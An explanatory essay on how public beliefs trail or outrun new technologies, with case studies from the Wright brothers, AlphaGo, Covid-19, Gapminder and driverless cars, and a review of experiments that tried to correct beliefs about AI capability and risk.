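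In May an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI announced ten further advances in August and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September. On 5 October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that the best models had become able to do mathematical research that year. They said that a model could produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

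Three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed early-career mathematicians between 17 September and 8 October for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% from graduate students and the rest from postdoctoral researchers. When asked whether their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months", 69.9% said it had fallen. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

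These people had unusually good access to AI. DeepTech reports that about 17% of them paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, whereas in March 4% of US adults had paid for any ChatGPT subscription. They could also understand and check the new results, which most people cannot. Some had seen AI do their own work. One respondent said a visiting student heard about an unsolved problem in the respondent's laboratory and then sent the laboratory's leader an AI-generated proof.

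The survey is weaker evidence about beliefs than the 70% suggests. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check, and people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. They did not question anyone before the summer, so respondents had to remember how their views had changed. The career question recorded whether the chance had fallen but not by how much, so a fall from 90% to 85% counted the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. It also did not mention AI, though the rest of the survey did. Some respondents mainly feared that universities would use AI as an excuse to cut posts, so they could have become gloomier about their careers without forming a higher opinion of AI.

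Some respondents did not claim to know where AI was heading. One thought it "nearly impossible to make any accurate prediction" about mathematics in the next few years. Almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions to open problems, so their answers were also soon out of date.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, publicly estimated in the autumn that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050. The proof came roughly a month after his estimate. DeepTech reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, took about six weeks to produce it, so they had probably begun before Tao spoke.

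## Earlier cases in which belief trailed or outran a technology

Tao's estimate was soon out of date. People stayed wrong about earlier technologies, and about some slower changes in the world, for anywhere from a few weeks to several decades. Such cases are easier to compare by asking the same questions about each: what had happened, what people believed, what evidence they could have found, how long the gap lasted, and what closed it.

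### The Wright brothers

Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew a powered aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. Their longest flight that day covered 852 feet. They spent the next two years improving the machine in a cow pasture near their home town of Dayton, Ohio, and on 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Then they stopped flying until the spring of 1908.

In the popular story, Americans refused for years to believe that the Wright brothers had flown. Van Hare (2016) tells it this way in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, quoting at length from a sceptical article in Scientific American. The magazine's editors had seen a report of a letter from the brothers in a Paris motoring paper. They doubted that anyone could make such flights near a fairly large town without a single reporter finding out, and pointed out that Samuel Langley, a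 famous scientist, had never managed to launch his own man-carrying machine.

Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (1906) appeared on 13 January 1906. Van Hare mistakenly dates it to January 1905, months before the flights it describes. The editors' doubts lasted only 12 weeks. When the Wrights supplied the names of 17 witnesses, the editors sent the witnesses a list of questions and received 11 replies. They accepted the flights on 7 April, in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), six months after the longest one. They had not doubted the Kitty Hawk flight, which the magazine had called successful in June 1904.

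The editors' doubts were reasonable. In January they had a second-hand claim from two people who wanted to sell a machine, with no photographs and hardly any named witnesses. They changed their minds when better evidence arrived, but they could have had it sooner. Fred Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, writes in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* that Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies, watched the brothers' first circular flight in September 1904. Root sent the magazine an eyewitness account, which the editor neither used nor checked.

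Writers on the Wright brothers disagree about why so few people knew about the flights, and Kelly blames disbelief. The brothers invited newspapers to their first trial at Dayton in 1904, and about a dozen reporters watched the engine misfire and the machine travel some 60 feet. One or two came back the next day, when the engine was still failing, and none returned after that. This is an almost pure case of the hot-stove effect, because the machine then improved greatly with no reporters there to see it. Later a Dayton editor asked Orville whether he had really stayed up for five minutes. Orville said they often did, and the editor concluded that it could not be news. Other journalists confused the aeroplane with powered balloons, which had already flown around Paris.

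Other accounts blame the brothers. According to East Carolina University, they avoided reporters and photographers in 1904 and 1905 for fear of giving away how they controlled the machine. Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed* attributes the long break in flying to the same fear. Their friend Octave Chanute urged them to compete for public prizes, but they refused. In Smithsonian Magazine's view, too, their secrecy left them open to ridicule.

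The two explanations fit different years. Until October 1905, the brothers flew in a field beside a tramline, where people could see them, and one Dayton editor admitted to Kelly that his paper had not believed the reports. From then until the spring of 1908, doubters had no flights to go and see. *Fliers or liars?* (Parks, 2011) reports that European newspapers were openly derisive in this period and that French ones called the brothers *bluffeurs*.

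Public flights ended the argument in 1908. National Geographic's *The Wright Brothers built this plane—and changed the world forever* describes a reporter who went to North Carolina "a pronounced skeptic" that May and left believing everything. On 8 August, Wilbur flew before a crowd near Le Mans in France, and Smithsonian Magazine treats his flights there over the following weeks as decisive. By then, people who needed to see a flight for themselves had been wrong for two years and ten months since the 24-mile flight, or more than four and a half years since Kitty Hawk. The US Army had signed a contract earlier, in February 1908, but made payment depend on a successful demonstration.

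People who hear about an unreleased AI model today are in a similar position to the editors in January 1906, because often the only people who have seen it work for the company that hopes to sell it.

### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. DeepMind published the result in January 2016 and arranged a match in March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won more titles than anyone else in the previous decade.

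Lee expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. Daily Herald's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016) reports that he judged AlphaGo from its October games, rated it slightly below himself, and thought it had not had enough time to improve. In CTV News's version of the story, he put it a few levels below himself. He added that in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess. Other Go professionals agreed and gave AlphaGo a 5% to 10% chance in each game, according to the University of Toronto, some of whose computer scientists had worked on the program. AlphaGo won four games to one (Hassabis, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016).

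Lee had probably judged the October version correctly. Before the match, CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, reported that DeepMind's engineers thought that version would have lost to him. They also said the current version was much stronger, but nobody else could test it. Lee had only ten early games to study, according to the University of Alberta's *UAlberta-spawned AlphaGo program takes on world's top player*. He misjudged the effect of five more months of training, which he could not see.

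DeepMind later published ratings that indicate how much those months mattered. On the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use, a player with a lead of *d* points should win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In its 2017 *Nature* paper on a successor program, DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 595 Elo points above the one that beat Fan Hui. By the Elo formula, the newer version would win about 97% of games between them.

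The professionals' estimate of 5% to 10% per game also left out how uncertain they should have been about AlphaGo's strength. If AlphaGo had a 10% chance in each game and the games were independent, its chance of winning the match would be less than 1%. But AlphaGo's unknown new strength would affect every game. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AlphaGo has improved enough to win 80% of its games against Lee, and that otherwise it would win only 2%. Its chance in any single game is still about 10%, but its chance of winning the match is about 9%. An expert could therefore have kept the same estimate for each game while giving AlphaGo about ten times the chance of winning the match.

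An anonymous forecaster on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of beating Lee Sedol, based on Fan Hui's level. The forecaster ranked this forecast among the five most confident of about 50. The forecaster expected AlphaGo to improve before the match in March but underestimated how much.

This gap lasted five months and closed within a week, because nobody could dispute the games' results. Of the cases here, it is the closest to judging AI by an old model. But Lee had studied the newest version that anyone outside DeepMind could examine, whereas someone who dismisses AI after using a free chatbot in 2024 could try a better one today. His situation is closer to that of today's experts, who cannot test unreleased models.

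### Covid-19 from January to March 2020

Covid-19, though a disease rather than a technology, is a well-documented case of belief lagging behind exponential growth. China's confirmed cases rose from 571 on 22 January 2020 to 9,692 on 30 January, doubling about every two days. In the United States, the confirmed total rose from fewer than 100 on 1 March to almost 190,000 on 31 March, doubling about 11 times, or once every 2.7 days.

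At that speed, slightly old information is badly wrong. If infections double every three days and tests detect them nine days late, the true number is already eight times what the official count implies. But the American figures also exaggerated the growth. Laboratories could test very few people in February and many more in March, so part of the recorded rise came from finding infections that had been there before.

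Many people were slow to worry. In the first half of February, 36% of Americans told Gallup that they were very or somewhat worried about being exposed to the virus, and in the first half of March 60% did. The share who told Pew Research Center that the outbreak was a major threat to the health of the US population rose from 47% on 10–16 March to 66% on 19–24 March. A 19-point rise in little more than a week is very fast for a poll, but confirmed cases rose more than tenfold over the same period.

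Some people became less worried about the virus. In polls by NPR, PBS NewsHour and Marist, the share who considered it a real threat, rather than blown out of proportion, fell from 66% in mid-February to 56% in mid-March. The fall came from the many Republicans who had changed their minds, so it had more to do with politics than with arithmetic.

Anyone could look up the case counts in February, but it was much less clear what they meant. After the Chinese government shut down Wuhan and other cities, growth there slowed sharply. Extending the January curve would have given more than 300 million Chinese cases by the end of February, when the official total was about 80,000. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had ended with about 8,000 cases worldwide, so people who expected this outbreak to fade had a recent precedent. The evidence against them became strong only in late February and early March, as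 the virus spread through Italy, Iran and South Korea.

The gap therefore lasted about a month. An experiment that March found that poor intuition about compound growth was part of the cause, but the timing of the polls suggests that events changed more minds than charts of case growth did. On 11 March the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the US government announced a ban on most travel from Europe, and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. These events were so close together that polls cannot separate their effects. The polls also measured worry, and a healthy 20-year-old could have understood the growth without being worried.

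### Gapminder's picture of the world

In 2017 the Swedish foundation Gapminder put 12 questions about the state of the world to about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would have produced four correct answers on average. Respondents averaged 2.2 (Gapminder, 2017).

Most of what people had missed was good news. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from 29.5% in 1997 to 9.1% in 2017, according to Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world's population living*. Asked how this share had changed, only 9% of respondents chose the right answer, "almost halved", ranging from 2% in Hungary to 25% in Sweden and Norway. In Gapminder's *Fact Question 1*, 7% knew that about 60% of girls in low-income countries finish primary school. The World Bank and the United Nations publish these figures for free.

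Commentators often say that such people have a picture of the world that is decades old, and answers to some survey questions can be used to estimate roughly how old. Gapminder's *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* told people that 58% of the world's population lived in low-income countries in 1990, then asked whether the share was now about 9%, 37% or 61%. A person who chose 61% was describing the world of about 1990, 30 years earlier. But the question supplied the 58% figure, and research on anchoring suggests that this would pull some answers towards 61%.

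Other wrong answers would also have been wrong in the past. In the United States, 66% of respondents thought the share of people in extreme poverty had almost doubled in 20 years, and 5% knew that it had halved, according to Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter. The share has not doubled over any 20-year period in recent history, so these respondents were wrong about the direction of change, not late to notice it. In *Thirty years ago, 56% of the world's population lived in low-income countries*, Gapminder attributes such mistakes to a general belief that the world is getting worse.

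Education did little to prevent such errors. Hans Rosling, the physician who co-founded Gapminder, gave his global health students five pairs of countries, each with one Asian and one European country, and asked which country in each pair had twice the child mortality of the other. Random guessing would average 2.5 correct answers. The students scored lower than that, and professors at the university scored about the same as chance, according to Bergensia. Students who simply didn't know would have scored near chance, so they must have shared a wrong belief.

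The design of the questions may exaggerate the problem. On poverty, girls' schooling and low-income countries, the right answer was always the most favourable of the three. A cautious person who chose the middle option each time would get all of these wrong, although they would be less mistaken than someone who chose the gloomiest. Results also depend on who answers. In Firstlinks' *Gapminder Test 2018 on Global Development*, 52% of 4,571 respondents were right about poverty, but they had chosen to take the quiz, and some may have read Rosling's book *Factfulness*, which contains the same questions. Even in this group, far more (95%) knew what climate experts expect to happen to global temperatures, a subject constantly in the news.

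No event has corrected public beliefs about extreme poverty, because the rate fell a little each year and no single day's fall was worth a headline. The slow pace also limits how wrong an outdated belief can be. The poverty rate took 20 years to fall by a factor of 3.2, while AI's time horizon grows by about that factor in a year at METR's older doubling time. Someone who updated their beliefs about AI as slowly as many people update their beliefs about poverty would make a much larger error.

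### Driverless cars

Public belief about driverless cars first ran ahead of the technology and may now lag behind it. Around 2016, carmakers and technology companies promised driverless cars within a few years but missed most of their deadlines. Many people expected them too, and Insurance Journal (2019) reported a survey in which 55% of respondents thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029. That prediction will almost certainly prove wrong.

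The public was less optimistic than this suggests. In 2018 only 19% of Americans told Gallup that driverless cars would be common within five years, according to Gizmodo, so most people avoided a mistake that well-informed companies made. Many were also wary of the cars themselves. In early 2017, near the height of the excitement, 78% were afraid to ride in one, the same share as a year earlier, according to a survey by the motoring organisation AAA reported in Fortune (2017).

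The cars did arrive, but later and in far smaller numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers without a driver. The table combines figures from Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News and the investment research company Sacra.

| Date | Waymo's rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| Early 2025 | About 200,000 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
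| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every six and a half months up to March 2026. At that rate, they would have reached about 1.2 million by November. The published figure is lower, and although it is only a minimum, other records also suggest that growth slowed. In California, Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides in September, about 357,000 a week, after a sluggish summer (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Someone who extrapolated from the spring would therefore have overestimated Waymo's autumn ridership.

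Waymo now operates about 4,000 vehicles. Its robotaxi service reached 14 cities in September, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), but most Americans still cannot use it where they live.

Public opinion of the cars' safety has hardly kept up with this expansion. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US adults, 65% thought a car with an average human driver was currently safer to ride in, and 7% thought a driverless car was. Only 38% thought driverless cars had become safer over the previous five years, and 22% thought they had become less safe.

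The majority is probably wrong about Waymo. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers do. Waymo made this comparison itself, and only for cities it selected. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the advantage has held as the service has grown to 50 million miles a quarter. Even that distance is too short to compare death rates reliably, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about 0.6 per 50 million. Crashes with injuries are much more common and give better evidence. YouGov also asked about "a driverless car" in general, so respondents might have been thinking of another company's cars or of partly automated ones.

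Few Americans have direct experience of driverless cars. Estimates of the share who have ridden in one range from 4% in YouGov's survey to about 10% in Gallup's. Batur and Pendyala found about one in fourteen in a survey of 8,567 adults in early 2026. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car were very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

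Riding in a robotaxi may reassure people, but people who are already comfortable with the idea are also more likely to ride in one. Comparing cities partly avoids this problem. InsideEVs reports that 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% in other cities. But Waymo did not choose its cities at random and may have started where people were already more willing.

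Availability alone has not been enough to make people trust driverless taxis. Waymo serves Los Angeles, but most of the 1,280 county residents in a University of Southern California survey doubted that the taxis were safe, and only 5% had recently used one, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

Polls over time show no clear sign that the gap is closing. The share of US drivers who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% in a year, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). But *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell over that period. Expectations, meanwhile, have risen again. In a Gallup poll released in April 2026 and described by Gizmodo, 31% of respondents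 thought driverless cars would be common within five years. Many Americans therefore expect the cars to spread soon and also consider them more dangerous than an average driver.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

Writers often cite the Wright brothers and AlphaGo because the doubters were wrong. If Lee Sedol had won 5–0, few writers would now quote his prediction, although his reasoning would have been the same. Such stories therefore cannot show how often people underrate a new technology.

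Suppose 1,000 inventors announce a breakthrough and 20 of them have made one. A sceptic who dismisses all of them is right 980 times. If later generations retell only the 20 successes, sceptics will seem to have always been wrong. The War Department had dealt with many unfounded claims before it turned the Wrights away in 1905. Kelly writes that it had received so many proposals for flying machines and perpetual motion that it answered with form letters. Doubters were right in 1989, when two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature and other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result.

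The same problem affects stories of excessive belief, such as the missed dates for driverless cars. Almost nobody writes about a technology that the public judged accurately throughout. Gapminder's surveys are a partial exception, because Gapminder questioned large samples and did not depend on a memorable story. But Gapminder chose the questions, so its results cannot show how outdated people's beliefs about the world are in general. To measure how often belief trails or outruns a technology, researchers would have to list the claims before anyone knew the outcomes, as forecasting tournaments do.

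Individual cases can show that a mechanism operates in real life and not only in a model or a laboratory. Dayton's reporters stopped looking after two bad days, and Lee misjudged a program by its earlier version. The cases also suggest why some gaps close faster than others. A flight or a game of Go has an obvious result that a crowd can witness, and both ended the argument within weeks. Poverty and road safety improve through small changes in a rate, which no one can witness, and wrong beliefs about them have lasted for years.

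If the same is true of AI, people should quickly accept that it can prove a famous theorem and only slowly notice that its medical answers contain fewer mistakes. Five hand-picked cases are too few to establish this. Researchers could test it by asking the same people about both kinds of ability every few months.

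## Experiments that tried to correct people's beliefs

Researchers have tried to correct people's beliefs about AI by giving them a statistic, a forecast, a warning, a video or half an hour to use the technology. They then measured what people believed, how worried they were and which policies they wanted. A treatment that changed one of these often did not change the others.

### Correcting estimates of growth

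The clearest success was with beliefs about the growth of Covid-19. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average they underestimated the growth by 46%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals.

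In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week then showed more of the real figures' upward curve than the control group's guesses did. They also supported social distancing more, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time.

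In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. The control group answered straight away. The other group first estimated the number on four dates in between, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Both groups knew the doubling time, so the improvement came from applying it one step at a time.

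In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third study with 124 German students that November. They told the students that US cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days in March, and asked for the total 15 days later. Doubling every three days gives 1.6 million, while adding 25,000 every three days gives 175,000. Students who received the doubling rule and space to work through the steps gave estimates 142% higher on average.

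The effect on policy views was weaker. Students who received help were more supportive of limits on social contact, but not clearly more supportive of closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. With four independent tests, there is a 19% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Jäckle and Ettensperger also found signs that 10% to 15% of participants in the original third study had answered carelessly, which would have pushed up its estimates.

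Better arithmetic did not guarantee a better forecast. Growth slowed as people stayed at home, so the real US total 15 days later was under 500,000. A student who did the sum perfectly would have predicted more than three times that number.

A similar exercise could help people whose picture of AI is out of date. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task AI can do doubles five times in 18 months, so someone who last looked 18 months ago should multiply the length they remember by 32. This estimate would be right only if the trend had held. People might also learn less from this exercise, since Lammers and colleagues thought their instructions worked where earlier ones had failed partly because the virus was so personally important and prominent in the news.

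### Expert forecasts and expert consensus

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people take AI more seriously when told to expect its effects sooner. In March 2024 they told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group, the control, received no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that among 2,440 participants, earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later ones. The three groups together were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

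When the forecasts are considered separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found it more believable than the others. That is plausible but unproven, because one forecast's effect can be significant and another's narrowly miss significance without the two effects differing reliably. Participants also hardly changed their views on when job losses would happen, although the forecasts were about that timing.

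Psychologists have tested consensus messages, which tell people how many experts agree, most thoroughly on climate change. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the perceived consensus is a "gateway belief". In their model, people who learn that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change become more convinced and more worried themselves, and then more willing to support action.

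In a study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested the consensus message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It raised people's estimates of the consensus by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. It raised their own belief in climate change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and did not directly raise support for public action.

Consensus messages can have lasting effects when they concern a simple personal decision. In 2021 Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told people in the Czech Republic that 90% of doctors trusted the Covid vaccines. Most people had thought the share was far lower. The vaccination rate was about 4 percentage points higher among those who were told, and the difference lasted for nine months.

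AI has no equivalent of the 97% figure for most questions about risk or the future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 77% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure, and the two would leave opposite impressions. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted took part, so neither percentage reliably measures the views of the whole profession. A message about what AI can already do would be easier to defend, because experts can check it, but it would soon need updating.

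Field also tried to change the experts' minds. He randomly gave each expert one of four short readings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI may be hard to control, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned no catastrophe. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including one about whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves.

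Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field thinks the experts may hold worldviews that are hard to change, but his experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and comparing two groups of that size would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Experts may also have known the arguments already, in which case five minutes of reading gave them little reason to change their minds.

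### Warnings and political messages

Some critics think that describing AI in humanlike language, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this between January and May 2026. Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without humanlike wording. For example, the humanlike version said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". After the researchers excluded people who did poorly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, including 97 who had read articles about the dangers of AI instead.

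Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the two wordings using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The study covered a single session, so repeated exposure over years could still matter.

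The 97 people who read the articles about dangers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37. That second result is less secure because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. They also didn't compare these readers with a control group.

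The same articles apparently did not change readers' expectations about work. The study used a combined measure of whether people think AI will match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, and whether they would prefer it to do so. On this measure, the evidence favoured no change by a factor of seven. This was the study's closest measure of beliefs about capability, so people can become more worried about AI without coming to think it is more capable.

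Political messages can change what people want from government, but the effect may not last. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictional politician. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

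The optimistic message mainly changed the views of pessimists, and the pessimistic message made optimists in particular more concerned about job losses. But when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, so the news may have outweighed the effect of a short text. Battiston and colleagues suggest that the effects of such messages fade faster than those of factual information.

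Campaigners may care more about action than accuracy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A false message can also do well in such a test. Stated willingness to act overstates a message's effect on what people do. In the three-country study, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI, but only around 3% did.

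Warnings meant to involve the public in decisions about AI could also discourage some people from taking part. Researchers in Vienna and Munich found that the more people believe AI destroys jobs, the less satisfied they are with democracy and the less they take part in debates about future technology. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that the researchers showed this link to be causal.

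### Seeing AI work and using it

Watching AI do a job is closer to watching the Wrights' public flights than reading about AI is. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Each worker knew the task well enough to judge the result, but a video does not show how often the model fails.

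Personal use had a different effect. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they asked everyone to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged half the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

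People in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology, and they viewed AI more favourably, although the researchers had predicted that using it would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were also more supportive of government retraining programmes, perhaps because they expected AI to help them but to harm others.

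Using AI may not always reassure people. The experiment used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for three short, ordinary tasks. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* reports the researchers' warning that workers may see more risk to themselves as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more. Someone who watches an agent finish a week of their work might react very differently from someone who gets help with an email. The participants had also already signed up for ChatGPT, and 30% used it at least weekly, so the experiment measured the effect of some extra use rather than a first encounter.

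OpenAI changed which models millions of people used when GPT-5 began choosing a reasoning model for them, but the published figures measure usage, not whether people's beliefs changed. The best evidence that experience corrects beliefs about capability is still the trivia experiment described earlier, in which people who learned the AI's true score after each round quickly reduced their overestimates.

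| Method | Beliefs about the facts | Worry | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth statistics (Covid-19) | Large increase in estimated growth | Not reported | More support for distancing, but clear for only one of four measures in Germany |
| Expert forecasts of job losses from AI | Little change in expected dates | Small increase | No change |
| Expert consensus (climate) | Moderate change in perceived consensus, slight change in people's own beliefs | At most a slight increase | No direct change |
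| Demonstrations and feedback (AI) | Quick correction of estimated trivia scores | Not reported | Videos affected support for automation taxes and regulation |
| Personal use (ChatGPT, 2023) | Not measured directly | Less fear of AI as a threat, no change in job worry | Less support for limits, more for retraining |

These results come from different populations and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest why correcting a fact sometimes changes policy views and sometimes doesn't. Someone who realises that infections will multiply has an obvious reason to support distancing. But learning that AI is more capable than they thought could lead people to want stricter rules, faster adoption or better retraining, depending on their values and on whom they expect to benefit. Better information could therefore make people's beliefs about AI more accurate without changing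 average support for any one policy.

### Who provides the evidence

AI companies know the most about the newest systems, but they profit when people think those systems are powerful. In the Future of Life Institute's quiz, only the people who knew the least about AI made the companies their first choice to decide how it should develop. An accurate statement from a company may therefore persuade few of the people who need it.

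An experiment published by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss in 1951 showed how much the source of an argument can affect whether people are persuaded. Students read identical articles attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. One article, on whether an atomic submarine could be built at that time, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's conclusion when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they did not. Four weeks later this gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

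People find a speaker more convincing when the message goes against the speaker's own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. A company that warns about its own AI seems to be speaking against its interests, but saying that a model is too dangerous to release also implies that it is extremely capable, which may attract investors and customers. The warning is more believable if the company gives up something valuable, for instance by forgoing sales or letting outsiders publish unfavourable results.

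Failed predictions make the problem worse. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable, with 80% of its forecasts coming true, or a promoter, with only 30% coming true. The listener should expect the next forecast to be right 55% of the time. If it fails, the chance that the source is reliable falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%

The listener should now expect only 41% of the source's forecasts to come true, and 34% after a second failure. This reasoning is sensible, but it can lead to a new mistake if the listener also discounts the source's reports about what AI can do today, which outsiders may be able to check.

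Some of the experts in Field's study reacted this way to extrapolations about AI. One compared them to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and another objected that nobody can predict the future from a trend. Menon and Zhang's experiment included a forecast for 2026. That year is nearly over without a large effect on employment, so anyone who remembers the forecast has a reason to doubt the next one. Communicators can limit this doubt by separating present results from forecasts, giving a probability with each forecast, and publishing the forecasts that failed.

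### What a fair demonstration would include

A demonstration can avoid some of these problems because viewers don't have to take the company's word for the result, but the company can still choose what to show. A system that succeeds on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a video of that success looks the same as a video of a reliable system. Independent testers should therefore choose the tasks in advance and publish every attempt.

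The tasks should include easy ones that the system sometimes fails as well as hard ones that it can do, because people tend to assume that a system that succeeds at something hard will succeed at anything easier. The system should also make enough attempts to reveal rare failures. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, which would be acceptable for drafting emails but not for prescribing drugs.

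Viewers also need to know how much a success costs. If each attempt costs $5 and a quarter of them succeed, a success costs $20 on average, plus the time someone spends checking which attempts worked. To judge whether that is cheap, viewers need to know how long a skilled person would take to do the same task and how much they would charge.

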